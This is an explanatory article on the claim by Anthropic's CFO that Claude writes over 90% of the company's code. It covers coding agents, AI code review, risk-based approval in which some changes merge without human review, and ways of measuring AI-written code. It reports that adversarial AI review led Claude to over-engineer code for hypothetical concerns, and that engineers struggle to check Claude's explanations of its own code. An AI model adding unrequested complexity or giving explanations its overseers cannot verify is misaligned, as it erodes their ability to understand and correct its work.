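# Anthropic's claim that Claude writes more than 90% of its code

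## What Anthropic's CFO said in May 2026

In May 2026 Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer of the AI company Anthropic, said that Anthropic's own AI writes more than 90% of the company's code. He was speaking on Invest Like the Best, Patrick O'Shaughnessy's podcast about business and investing, in an episode released on 13 May. Business Today quoted him as saying, "90 plus percent of our code is actually written by Claude Code." Claude Code is a program that Anthropic sells to software developers and also uses in its own work.

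Business Insider reported the remark the same day, according to DigitalToday. TechSpot compared the figure with those that Google, Microsoft, Snap and others had given for their own code, and Anthropic's was the highest on the list. TechSpot also credited the 90% to Claude, whereas the original remark credited Claude Code. The two names refer to different things, although the difference matters less here than it might seem.

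### Anthropic, Claude and Claude Code

Anthropic was founded in 2021. *Machine Gods* (Roose and Newton, 2026) describes the early company as fewer than 200 people in a cramped office, preoccupied with AI safety and not much interested in business. Anthropic announced Rao's appointment as CFO in May 2024 (Anthropic, 2024), and by November 2026 it had sold shares to the public in a record-breaking offering. Rao's career is in finance, including the same post at the retailer Fanatics Commerce, so the 90% figure came from the person who oversees Anthropic's spending, not from someone who runs its engineering.

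Claude is Anthropic's family of large language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text and can then write text in reply to a request. Such models turned out to be good at writing computer code, which is also text. Rao told O'Shaughnessy that coding was the first field in which a jump in the models' ability brought a jump in use and revenue. Anthropic's annualized sales rose from about $9 billion at the start of 2026 to more than $30 billion by the end of March.

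Claude Code lets one of these models work on a developer's own computer. Anthropic's *Overview* describes a tool that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands. The model does the reasoning, and the software around it carries out the model's instructions. Employees can also get code from Claude in an ordinary chat window, so "written by Claude" is a broader claim than "written by Claude Code". At a company whose engineers work mainly through Claude Code, the two percentages should be similar.

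Anthropic earns money from the product Rao was praising. That is a reason to ask where the number came from, though it doesn't suggest the number is false.

### How the remark came up

Most of Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026), which runs for an hour and sixteen minutes, is about subjects other than Claude's share of Anthropic's code. O'Shaughnessy introduces compute as the central topic, meaning the chips and data-centre capacity that AI companies need to train their models and run them for customers. Rao said that it took up 30 to 40% of his working time as Anthropic's CFO. The company goes bankrupt if it buys too much compute, and cannot serve its customers or keep up with its rivals if it buys too little.

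Anthropic divides its compute between developing new models, serving customers and letting its own employees use Claude. Rao said that if Anthropic stopped its staff from using the models, it could use the freed compute to serve billions of dollars' worth of customer demand. He cited the 90% figure as part of his case for giving staff access.

Rao made the claim about sixteen minutes into the conversation, according to the machine-made transcript in sozai.app's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*. O'Shaughnessy had asked about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human direction, and whether the first company to achieve it would pull away from everyone else. Rao answered that progress was speeding up and that the scaling laws, the regular way in which models improve as developers give them more data and compute,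 still held. He then made the claim about 90% of the code and added that Claude Code had written much of Claude Code itself. Immediately afterward, he said that Anthropic gives up revenue to keep compute for internal use because its current models help build the next ones.

Rao did not say what counted as "our code" or how Anthropic had arrived at the number, and specified no period beyond "right now". O'Shaughnessy did not ask, and about a minute later spoke of employees who no longer write code themselves, as if the figure were 100%. Rao was more careful when asked whether Anthropic would eventually need people at all, answering that the models assist the company's research but do not do all of it, and that skilled people still set its direction.

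Rao also said in the interview that Claude prepares Anthropic's monthly financial review, and that the document is 90 to 95% ready before a person takes over. This figure is easy to confuse with the one for code, but it describes how complete one document is, not how much of the company's software Claude wrote. Following a small piece of software from when it is written to when it reaches a customer helps show what the code figure might mean.

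### From a line of code to a running product

Take an online shop that promises free delivery on orders of $50 or more. Somewhere in the shop's software, a programmer has written the rule down:

```
if order_total > 50:
    delivery_fee = 0
```

These two lines of code contain a mistake. The sign `>` means "more than", so a customer who spends exactly $50 still pays for delivery. Replacing it with `>=`, "more than or equal to", fixes the mistake by adding one character to one line.

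The rule is one small part of the shop's codebase, all the files that make up its software. Many people work on those files at once, and if they all edited the shared version directly, they would soon break each other's work. So the programmer makes the repair on a branch, a separate copy of the code, and then opens a pull request on GitHub, a website that stores a large part of the world's software. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines a pull request as a proposal to merge changes from one branch into another. It shows the old line next to the new one and gives colleagues a place to discuss the change.

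In a code review, another programmer, or these days an AI, then reads the proposed change and looks for errors. A reviewer might ask whether the shop applies the same rule anywhere else, such as on the invoice. Meanwhile, an automated system called continuous integration builds the software with the change included and runs tests on it. One test might place an imaginary order for exactly $50 and confirm that the delivery fee is zero.

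If all goes well, the team merges the pull request and the new line becomes part of the shared codebase. GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request* describes a setting that merges a pull request automatically once it meets the team's requirements. A team can also close a pull request without merging it, or reverse it after the merge if it causes harm.

Customers see no change until the shop installs the new version on the computers that run its website. Programmers call that live system "production" and its code the "production codebase".

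Much code is never reviewed or merged. The programmer might, for example, write a thirty-line script that searches the past year's orders to count the customers who had overpaid, run it once and delete it. Research produces a lot of such code, because an experiment often needs a program that has no use after the result is in. Rao described Anthropic's core as still a research lab, so the company presumably writes plenty of it.

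### Autocomplete, chatbots and coding agents

AI has helped programmers at every stage of this process for some years, but the kind of help has changed, and so has what it means to say that an AI writes code.

The early tools worked like the word suggestions on a phone. When the shop's programmer typed `if order_total`, the tool suggested a likely ending for the line, which the programmer could accept or ignore. From 2021 to 2024 most AI coding products did little more than this, according to the magazine article *How Claude Code Is Reshaping Software—and Anthropic*. They saved typing, but the programmer still had to decide which file to open and where in it to type, and had to know roughly what the line should contain.

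With a chatbot, the programmer can describe a problem in ordinary language, such as customers who spend exactly $50 being charged for delivery. The chatbot replies with corrected code, sometimes with an explanation. It can write a whole function or file, far more than the end of a line. But the programmer has to find the relevant code and paste it in, then copy the answer back and run it to see whether it works. If it fails, the programmer gives the chatbot the error message and tries again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's staff worked this way from 2023 to 2025, using chatbots for short pieces of code.

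A coding agent takes over the carrying back and forth. It is an AI system that reads files, edits code, runs it and reacts to the results. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop with three phases: the model gathers context, takes an action and verifies the result, then repeats until it has finished the task. The company's example is a user who types "fix the failing tests". Applied to the shop, the steps might go like this:

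1. The agent runs the shop's tests and finds that the one for a $50 order fails.
2. It reads the error message, which reports a delivery fee where the test expected none.
3. It searches the codebase for the files that deal with delivery fees.
4. It reads those files and finds the faulty comparison.
5. It changes `>` to `>=`.
6. It runs the tests again to check that they pass.

Nobody plans these steps in advance. After each step, the result goes back to the model, which uses it to choose the next one. If the second test run showed a new failure on the invoice page, for example, the agent would investigate that page. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent can take dozens of actions in a row, while the user can watch, interrupt or redirect the work. An agent can also prepare the change for a pull request. The programmer still has to state the task at the beginning and judge the outcome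 at the end.

Agents of this kind reached the market in early 2025, when the startups Cursor and Windsurf released theirs and Anthropic released Claude Code. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* introduced the tool that February as a "limited research preview" and reported that in early tests it had finished, in a single pass, tasks that would take a person 45 minutes or more. Boris Cherny, the engineer who created Claude Code, has acknowledged that the first versions often made errors or got stuck in expensive loops. By mid-2026, Anthropic was describing agents that delegate hours of work to other agents.

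A figure like Rao's would have been hard to reach with autocomplete, which needs a person at the keyboard for every line. With an agent, an engineer can produce a working change without typing any code. The 90% therefore reflects a change in how engineers work as much as an improvement in the models, and engineers can still be busy all day even if Claude writes that much of the code.

### 90% of what?

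It is unclear how much "our code" covers. Suppose that the shop's programmer repairs one line of the delivery rule by hand and Claude writes a 30-line script to find overcharged customers. If the shop merges only the repair, Claude has written about 97% of the day's code but none of the merged code. A footnote to *When AI builds itself* says that the estimates of 90% or more from Anthropic's leaders include scripts and experimental code, while by the company's count of merged lines, Claude wrote more than 80% in May 2026. It is also unclear whose code Rao meant. Cherny has said that half of Anthropic's sales team uses Claude Code every week, and the total may or may not include what they make with it.

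Rao did not say whether the 90% referred to lines of code, pull requests or some other unit. Claude could write 90% of the lines but a smaller share of the pull requests if it wrote the long changes and people wrote the short ones. Anthropic would also need a rule for whom to credit when an engineer rewrites half of Claude's code before merging it. Companies do not all count the same way. TechSpot warned that some published figures refer to new code and others to shipped code or to work done with AI assistance.

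It is even harder to say what the figure means for Anthropic's output. Rao connected it with faster development of new models, about 30 product and feature releases in January 2026, and a decision to hire more people. He may be right, but the share alone doesn't establish any of these connections. Anthropic itself calls lines of code an imperfect measure that reflects quantity more than quality. The shop's customers would benefit more from the one-character fix to their bills than from the thirty-line script that counted the mistakes, yet a percentage of lines gives the script thirty times the weight.

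## How Claude writes code at Anthropic and how it is checked

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), which Anthropic published in October, describes in detail how the team behind Claude Code takes a change from idea to release. Wang and two colleagues put Claude's share of the program's own code at about 90%. The team keeps its code outside the monorepo, the single large codebase that most of the company shares, so other teams at Anthropic may follow somewhat different rules.

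If a user complained that Claude Code drops the last line of any text they paste into it, the fix would go through the steps Wang describes.

### From a complaint to a pull request

The work can start on an engineer's laptop or in Slack, the chat program where Anthropic's staff can message Claude much as they would a colleague. The engineer states the goal, in this case that pasted text should arrive whole. Claude also needs a way to tell whether it has succeeded, so the team gives it a check, such as a test, a build of the program or a screenshot to compare with the design, and asks it to show the output, according to Wang. For this goal, the check might be a test that pastes three lines and counts how many arrive.

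Claude then reads, edits and tests in a loop, as it did with the shop's delivery rule, until the new test and the older ones pass. It also runs a linter, a program that looks for suspicious or untidy code without executing it. Claude makes all the choices along the way unless the engineer interrupts.

Next, a second agent reads the diff, the list of lines that the change adds and removes. It works in a fresh context, without the conversation that led to the change. If the first agent wrongly concluded early on that the fault affects only short texts, the second agent doesn't start from that conclusion and is more likely to notice the mistake. However, both agents run on Claude models, so they may well miss some of the same mistakes.

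All of this happens before anyone opens a pull request. On the Claude Code team, Claude has reviewed and corrected most changes at least once before anyone asks a person to review them.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures how users and Claude divide decisions, based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 users between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each prompt led to around ten actions by Claude.

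Those figures describe Claude Code's users in general, and Anthropic's own engineers may delegate more. The study also left out sessions that run without a person at the keyboard. These make up a substantial share of use, and Claude presumably makes more of the decisions in them.

At Anthropic, the idea for a change can also come from Claude. In a June talk reported in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Boris Cherny said that in most Claude Code sessions another Claude does the prompting. He said that on many mornings he wakes up to pull requests for changes that were Claude's own idea, which Claude has already tested and illustrated with screenshots. Claude has begun to find such ideas by scanning bug reports on GitHub and messages on Twitter and Slack. In these cases Cherny decides at the end whether he wants the change, but he does not set the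 goal.

### Dozens of changes a day from one engineer

An agent can work unattended for a while, so one engineer can run several at once. In January 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) quoted a post in which Cherny said he had shipped 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. He said he no longer made even small edits by hand.

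In an eight-hour day, 22 pull requests leave about 22 minutes for each, and 27 leave about 18. That time includes stating the task, judging the result and everything else in the working day. Cherny did not say how large the changes were, and some may have been as small as the one-character repair to the shop's delivery rule. Even for small changes, that pace leaves little time for close reading, so he must have relied heavily on tests and other agents.

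By June he was giving larger numbers, saying that he had managed a few hundred agents on the morning of his talk and that on some days the number reached thousands or tens of thousands. One person can't talk to that many agents individually, so a main agent splits a job into pieces and hands them to sub-agents, which are also instances of Claude.

Cherny showcased Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Its creator, Jared Sumner, used Claude to rewrite it from one programming language into another in six days, a job that Cherny said would have taken a human team about a year. Lichtenberg advised caution because Sumner knows Bun better than anyone else and was the best person to supervise the work. A rewrite also suits agents unusually well because the new program should do the same thing as the old one when given the same input, an exact standard that most new features lack.

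### How often Claude succeeds

The missing line of pasted text is an easy problem in one respect, because everyone knows what a correct result looks like. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a harder problem. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, the programs that train AI models on large clusters of chips. An engineer gave Claude little besides access to the cluster and some text about the incident.

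Claude worked through the running jobs and tested one environment setting at a time. These settings are kept outside the code and control how a program runs. If a job crashes with a setting on and runs normally with it off, and nothing else changes, that setting is very probably involved. Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, which normally helps programmers look for faults. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. The investigation took about two hours, and Anthropic says a person would normally have needed two to three days.

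The comparison relies on an estimate, because nobody also solved the problem the slow way. Anthropic also chose the example, and the task suited an agent that can run one trial after another without getting tired. Even so, the time saved matters during a live incident.

Anthropic sorts sessions into trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended tasks, and the crashing jobs were open-ended. Claude's success rate on open-ended tasks rose from about 26% in November 2025 to 76% in May 2026. Another Claude model judged the sessions, and it counted one as a success if the agent had clearly done what the user asked without needing corrections.

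The rise in the success rate is more credible than the 76% figure itself, because a judge that was consistently somewhat too generous would overstate the rate in both months but could still get the improvement about right. The judge sees only the session, so a repair that an engineer accepts can count as a success even if the engineer later discovers that it broke something else. A Claude judge may also be too easily persuaded by reasoning that resembles its own.

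The mix of tasks may also have changed, and Anthropic warned that such changes can move the rate in the short term. Engineers who have come to trust Claude may now give it harder problems, in which case the true improvement is larger than 50 points. They may also have started giving it vague but simple requests that they used to handle themselves, which would make the true improvement smaller. Anthropic reported that its staff are correcting Claude or taking over from it less and less often, but this is hardly separate evidence, since the judge's definition of failure includes the need for corrections.

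The measured success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. In the study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that people in software occupations at least partly succeeded in 89% of the sessions that produced code. Only 34% were "verified" successes, meaning full success with hard evidence of it, such as passing tests, a matching pull request or the user's explicit confirmation. Many of the others probably went well without leaving such evidence. The study can't be used to correct the 76% figure, because its users and tasks differ from those behind that figure.

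### Tests and AI reviewers

In the missing-line example, the agent has now opened a pull request. Continuous integration builds the program and tests it on each operating system. Suppose the new test passes on a Mac but fails on Windows, where many programs mark the end of a line with two characters instead of one. A failed check blocks the merge, so the agent reads the error, adjusts the repair and submits it again. People chose the required checks earlier, so nobody has to make a decision at this step.

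Claude also reviews the pull request. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and other agents then vote on whether each reported bug is real. The vote is needed because an agent told to find bugs will usually report something, and engineers who get many false alarms with every change soon stop reading them. The system ranks the remaining reports by severity. A separate review looks for security holes. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.

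Cherny said in June that the team of Claude reviewers catches "pretty much every bug". But when Anthropic looked back at incidents on claude.ai, its chat website, it found that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind those incidents before they reached users.

Both statements could be true. Every bug in the retrospective test had already got past the checks of its day, including engineers whom Anthropic ranks among the best in the world at such work, so a reviewer might catch nearly all ordinary mistakes and still catch only a third of these bugs. Anthropic did not say how many false alarms the reviewer raised, and the test is incomplete without that number. A reviewer that flagged every change would have caught all of the bugs too, but it would be useless in practice. The AI reviewer in the test would have missed two-thirds of the bugs, so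 the result supports adding an AI reviewer to the other checks but gives little reason to remove any of them.

AI review can also go on too long. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. Finding old bugs is useful, but it shouldn't delay an unrelated fix, such as a repair to the paste function.

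*Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) quotes a related complaint from Anthropic's engineers about adversarial review, in which one model tries to find flaws in another's work. They called it incredibly effective in many ways but "myopic", because it led Claude to over-engineer parts of a system to address hypothetical concerns. For example, one agent might point out that a user could paste a billion lines, and another would then complicate the program to handle a case that never occurs in practice. Skilled engineers had to steer Claude away from such additions. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, has had the same experience in his own projects.

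### Who approves the change

A program called a classifier sorts pull requests by risk and determines whether each needs approval from two people, one or none. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The repair to the paste function might need one approval or none, while a change to how Claude Code asks permission before deleting files would presumably be rated riskier.

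Wang says the team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human in the loop, who can be the author. A change can therefore reach the shared codebase after only the engineer who asked for it has looked at it, and that engineer need not have read every line. Wang argues that whether a person has read the code is a poor guide to what could go wrong with it, and that it is better to ask which check, automated or human, is most likely to catch a particular kind of failure.

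Anthropic's statements about human approval became less categorical over the year. In June, Cherny said that Claude does the review but a human still approves. By October, the Claude Code team had a category of changes that needed no person's approval. Anthropic's *Claude on call*, by Sachin Malhotra, an engineer on the continuous integration team, states that every pull request has a named human owner and every change requires approval before it merges. Malhotra doesn't say that a person must give the approval. Naming an owner ensures that someone is responsible when a change goes wrong, but it doesn't ensure that someone has checked the change.

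The team monitors whether less human review leads to more problems. It tracks how many people approve each pull request, how much they comment and how long changes wait for review. It also tracks how often it has to revert a merged change and how often incidents occur. If those rates rise, engineers are spending the time they saved on review fixing problems instead.

So far the published numbers look good. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests to Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The number of reverted pull requests may still have gone up. If a team goes from reverting 5% of 1,000 merged pull requests to reverting 3% of 2,000, the share falls by 40%, but the number of reverts rises from 50 to 60.

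The share of reverts also leaves out some faults, because the team can respond to a bad change by switching the feature off or writing another fix instead of reverting it. Wang published the figures in mid-October, when problems with changes from September had had only a few weeks to appear. The share would also fall if changes became smaller or safer, even if Claude made as many mistakes as before on the difficult ones.

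### After the merge

An approved change enters a merge queue, where the tests run once more against the newest version of the codebase. This can catch conflicts between changes that work on their own. For example, if another engineer has just renamed a function that the paste repair uses, both pull requests may pass their tests but break the program when combined.

The team then releases the repair in stages, behind a feature flag that can turn it on or off without anyone installing a new version. Anthropic's employees get it first, then customers who have chosen to receive the latest release, and later those on the stable release. The author of the change and the engineer on call watch for problems and can switch it off, fix it or revert it.

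The team manages with less human reading of code largely by making mistakes easy to undo. This works well for a bug like the missing line, which users report and which does no lasting harm, but less well for a security hole that an attacker has already used or a fault that nobody notices for months.

Claude also helps when the checking system breaks. Malhotra says that one evening a colleague reported that about 44 tests on a new service were not running. This is dangerous because a test that never runs can't fail, so every change looks fine. Claude found that the tests had disappeared when someone turned on a feature flag that morning, and concluded that it would be safe to turn the flag off. Malhotra asked the colleague to do so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that things were back to normal.

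Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after such an incident begins, according to Anthropic. In the fastest cases, Claude names the cause in its first report within four minutes. The post gives no figure for how often the first analysis is correct. Malhotra acknowledges that Claude is not always right the first time and that human intuition and experience still matter. Claude usually proposes a fix as a pull request, which the on-call engineer reviews, merges and deploys.

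### When the tests could not keep up

By mid-2026, agents were producing changes faster than Anthropic's systems could test and store them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the number of continuous integration jobs grew 25-fold in six months. A job is an automated task, such as building the program or running a group of tests. A single change can trigger many jobs, which run again each time an agent revises its work.

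Anthropic was already trying to avoid running every test on every change by using test impact analysis, which works out which tests a change could affect. In the online shop, a change to the delivery fee requires the tests for fees and invoices but not the test for password resets. To find the right tests, a program has to know which files depend on the one that changed, which files depend on those, and so on. In a large codebase, these dependencies keep changing as other people and agents merge their work.

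This selection service also became a bottleneck. Galbraith (2026) writes in *CI is changing* that the service could not keep up with the number of jobs, so Anthropic often reran tests that a change did not need, which added work to an already overloaded system. Galbraith's company sells continuous integration services, so it benefits when people think their own are too slow. But Anthropic gives a similar account, saying it patched the service three times before it found a sustainable solution.

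Anthropic (2026) also named source control, the system that stores a codebase and its history, as its biggest development bottleneck. The company said it merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day in September. The September figure seems to be a peak. In the company's chart, which Willison reproduced, the busiest day was 9 September, with 30,401 merges, while the level in early September was about 17,000 a day. That level is about seven times the May average, rather than twelve times, but it is still a very large number of changes to test.

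Anthropic had used Git, the standard source control system, which gives every user a complete copy of a project and its history so that people can work offline and independently. But the files in Anthropic's monorepo take up more than 25 gigabytes compressed, and continuous integration fetched the code about 25 million times a day. Copying all the files each time would have meant moving more than 600 million gigabytes a day. *Anthropic's Scion* (Newman, 2026) notes that, at the peak, the company ran several hundred internal copies of the codebase to spread the load.

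Seven people replaced Git with a system called Scion in five months, and built a new code review tool, Antique, alongside it. Scion does not support offline work, but one of its engineers said this hardly mattered because Claude is by far its heaviest user and is always online. Jobs now fetch the code in seconds instead of minutes, and that change alone gave continuous integration 25% more processor capacity. By mid-July nearly all changes to the monorepo went through Antique and no longer counted as pull requests, so any comparison of pull requests over the year has to include Antique's change requests.

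### Is Claude's code as good as a person's?

Anthropic defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. It considers the evidence clear that Claude's code works. On whether engineers can understand and build on it, Anthropic wrote that many of its staff believe Claude's code was worse than the company's human-written code in late 2025 and roughly equal to it by mid-2026, though it acknowledged that the staff did not all agree. Elsewhere in the same article, Anthropic stated as fact that the two were roughly equal and predicted that Claude's code would be strictly better within the year.

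The company gave no measurement to support this, only the opinion of people who build the model and use it every day. They are well placed to judge, but they also have reasons to be proud of the model. A fair test would ask engineers to rate changes of similar size and difficulty, or add a feature to them, without knowing whether Claude or a person wrote each one. Anthropic might now struggle to run such a test on its own new code, because its engineers write so little by hand and the code they do write is unlikely to be typical.

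A comparison of merged code would also measure more than Claude's ability. By the time Claude's code is merged, it has passed tests and AI review, and an engineer may have asked for changes. If the merged code is as good as what people used to write, then the whole process produces code of that quality, but Claude may not do so alone.

The falling share of reverts on the Claude Code team is encouraging, but it doesn't show how Claude compares with people either. Nolan reported in January that Claude Code already wrote about 90% of its own code, the same share the team gave in October, so a switch from human to AI authors didn't cause the improvement between June and September. Better models and better checks are the obvious possible causes.

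Honeycomb, a company outside Anthropic, sells tools for monitoring software. Its *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that the company's merges on peak weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74, while the share of new code it attributes to AI rose from almost nothing to at least 82.6% in June 2026. Incidents grew roughly in proportion to the number of changes, so the average change was about as likely to cause an incident when AI wrote most of the code as when people did.

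This fits the idea that AI code works about as well as human code, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a single company that was also taking steps to keep its systems stable, and there was no comparison group. Parity may also not be enough, because customers notice the total number of incidents rather than the rate per change. Honeycomb made about 2.5 times as many changes with the same risk in each, so it had about 2.5 times as many incidents. If Anthropic merges seven times as many changes as it did in May, the risk per change has to fall to a seventh of what it was to keep the total number of incidents the same.

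Incidents and reverts are also weak evidence of whether the code is easy to understand. Nolan cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said in January that models make subtle conceptual errors, overcomplicate code and leave behind code that the program no longer uses. Tests are poor at finding the last two faults, because a program can have them and still produce all the right answers. Anthropic's engineers described the same kind of fault, over-engineering, in October, nine months and several models later. So I would treat the claim of parity as unproven on this point. Unnecessary code also affects the 90% figure, because a model that writes three lines where one would do raises its share of the code.

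Claude can also clean up code, which may partly make up for the problem. Cherny said that Anthropic runs automated routines in which Claude repeatedly improves the codebase. Anthropic says that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors in the company's programming interface a thousand times rarer. The work had long been deferred and would not otherwise have been done. Such cleanup could improve a codebase overall even if the average new line were slightly worse than a person's.

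The effect on people's understanding of the code is less clear. InfoQ reported, from the team's own account, that nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code's codebase. That is probably true of most large programs, but in the past someone had usually written each part by hand and could explain it. Wang says code review serves both to find faults and to share understanding, and agents that read code for people only find faults. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". On such days the engineer depends on Claude to explain code that Claude wrote, and would struggle to notice if the explanation were wrong.

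## How a company calculates the share of code written by AI

A figure like Rao's 90% is a fraction:

```
AI-written share = code credited to AI / all code counted
```

To calculate the share of code written by AI, a company has to choose a unit of measurement, which code to include, and how much an AI must contribute for code to count as AI-written. There is no standard for any of these choices. In October 2025, Boris Cherny told NPR that Claude Code wrote most of the code but declined to give a percentage. Michigan Public (2025) quoted him as saying that Anthropic was "still working on the science" needed for a precise number.

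### Characters, lines, commits or pull requests

Suppose a programmer at the online shop writes 199 lines of a new returns page by hand, Claude adds one more, and the page is the day's only pull request. Claude has written 0.5% of the lines, but the shop can also truthfully say that 100% of that day's pull requests contained code by Claude.

Anthropic gives companies that use Claude Code a dashboard with figures for both merged pull requests and lines of code. It counts a merged pull request as written with Claude Code if even one line came from Claude. This is a sensible measure of how widely a team uses the tool, but it is almost no help in estimating how much of the code Claude wrote. Even for lines, the dashboard's announcement, *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics*, refers to code committed with Claude Code's "assistance", and someone repeating the number can easily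 change "assisted by AI" to "written by AI".

Counting lines gives a line with only a closing bracket as much weight as a dense formula. Anthropic's dashboard reduces this problem by ignoring empty lines, lines of three characters or fewer, and lines that contain only brackets. Counting characters instead of lines avoids the problem but gives more weight to long names and comments.

Some companies count commits instead of lines. A commit is a saved set of changes to the code. In *How We Measured 65% AI-Written Code (And Why Lines Don't Matter)* (2026), Jonathan Barazany, who is in charge of AI at the payments company Nayax, argues that two developers can complete the same task with very different numbers of lines, whereas a commit represents a piece of work. But developers also divide the same work into different numbers of commits, and a commit with one line counts as much as a commit with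 a thousand.

The share also depends on which code is counted. JetBrains' *AI activity and impact* divides committed AI lines by all committed lines. A company can instead count only code merged into the main branch, or also include scripts that nobody ever commits. In October 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about 50% of Anthropic's merged lines, but probably closer to 90% of all code that was at all useful. These were an outsider's estimates, based partly on private conversations with Anthropic's staff.

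### Counting accepted characters

In the days of autocomplete, a code editor could record every suggestion that a programmer accepted and every character they typed. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, described how Google turned those records into a percentage:

```
accepted AI characters / (accepted AI characters + typed characters)
```

The result was 50%, which means Google's engineers accepted as many characters from the AI as they typed themselves. The formula left out anything they pasted.

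Counting pasted text can greatly lower AI's calculated share of code. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) gives two figures for the same four weeks of March 2025. AI's share was 28.7% if the total included pastes of under 1,000 characters, and 70.6% if it didn't. If both figures are right, about 29 of every 100 characters came from accepted suggestions, 12 from typing and 59 from pastes.

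It is hard to say which figure is better. Much of the pasted text was presumably existing code that an engineer had moved or copied, so nobody wrote it that month. Some of it may have come from a chatbot, in which case an AI wrote it but neither figure counts it as AI-written.

The formula counts an accepted suggestion even if the engineer deletes it a minute later. It also works poorly for agents, which can write a whole file without anyone typing or accepting anything.

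Windsurf, a coding tool now owned by the AI company Cognition, deals with both problems by measuring the code when the programmer commits it. Cognition's *Percentage of Code Written* divides the AI's surviving bytes by the sum of those bytes and the surviving bytes the programmer typed. In most code, a byte is one character. If the AI writes 1,000 bytes and the programmer deletes 900 of them before committing, the AI gets credit for 100. Neither the AI nor the programmer gets credit for large pastes or moved files.

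Until June 2025, Windsurf left its agent's edits out of the calculation, and most customers had percentages between 30 and 50. When the company began to count the agent's code, the percentages jumped overnight, although no customer had changed how they worked. Cognition now tells customers to expect 85% or more, and often over 95%. It recommends using the metric to track whether a team is getting more out of the tool over time, rather than as an absolute measure of productivity. That works only as long as the company doesn't change the formula.

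### Matching merged lines to an agent's logs

A coding agent can log everything it writes, and a company can compare that log with the code that ends up in the codebase. Anthropic has published the rules its customer dashboard uses, but its internal count may use different ones.

When a team merges a pull request, the system compares the added lines with what Claude wrote in Claude Code sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and two days after it. It first standardizes spacing and quotation marks and converts everything to lower case, so that trivial differences don't prevent a match. It counts the matching lines as Claude's.

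The system skips files that ordinary software produces automatically, such as lock files, which list the exact version of every outside package a program uses. A lock file can contain thousands of lines that neither Claude nor a person wrote.

Anthropic calls the result a deliberate underestimate. If a pull request waits a month for approval, the session that produced it falls outside the 21 days and the code isn't counted as Claude's. The dashboard also leaves out developers who use Claude Code through Anthropic's programming interface instead of a company account, and code copied from the Claude website has no Claude Code session to match. The system could also overcount Claude's share. If a programmer types a common line that Claude wrote in the same file a week earlier, the system has no obvious way to tell the two apart.

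The same dashboard also shows "lines of code accepted", a number that is much more likely to be too high. It counts the lines that users accept and ignores later deletions. Barazany points out that when an agent works on its own, its lines count as accepted automatically. A programmer could delete all 500 lines of a failed attempt and the counter would still show 500.

Cursor uses a similar matching method. According to Cursor's *Usage Analytics*, the tool stores a signature for each line its AI suggests and looks for the same signatures in the author's later commits. If a formatting program changes the line before it is committed, the signature may no longer match. Cursor labels all unmatched code "Other". This category includes generated code, AI code whose signature no longer matches and code from rival tools such as Claude Code, though a customer might assume that people wrote all of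 it.

Cursor has changed its calculation as well. In the forum thread *Dashboard AI Share of Committed Code metrics changed*, a customer remembered the dashboard showing 18% for October 2025 but later found that it showed about 40% for the same month. Cursor's staff replied that the company had refined the calculation to make it more accurate, and that different filters could also affect the number.

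### Counting commits that an AI has signed

A method that takes less work is to count the commits that the coding agent labels as its own. According to Anthropic, Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as a co-author to each commit it makes, unless the user changes or disables this setting. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026) explains that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar default, which users can also disable. The company then divides the number of labeled commits by the total number of commits.

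Nayax counted the commits signed by Claude in a pilot with 30 to 40 engineers and found that they made up 65% of the total. Barazany believes the real share was closer to 80%, because some engineers had let Claude write the code but made the commit themselves out of habit, which left it unsigned. He learned this by asking them, so the 80% is a rough estimate, but 65% was almost certainly too low.

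People outside a company usually can't ask its developers which code AI wrote. *Agent or Human?* (2026) reports that, in one public collection, 5% of the 6,618 pull requests labelled as human contained explicit signs of an agent. Checking for such signs can't detect AI use that leaves no trace, as *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) points out.

Signatures can also overstate an AI's share of the code. TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow* reports that Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, had begun to list the company's assistant, Copilot, as co-author of commits by people who had not used it. Microsoft reversed the change after complaints. Even a correct signature covers the whole commit, so if a person writes 990 lines and Claude adds ten, all 1,000 can be counted as Claude's.

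In January 2026 Cursor published a draft of *Agent Trace*, a common format that any tool could use to record AI and human contributions to a codebase. If enough tools adopted it, companies would have less need to reconstruct afterwards which code AI wrote. It still wouldn't help with code pasted from a chatbot that keeps no such record.

### Lines that both a person and Claude have changed

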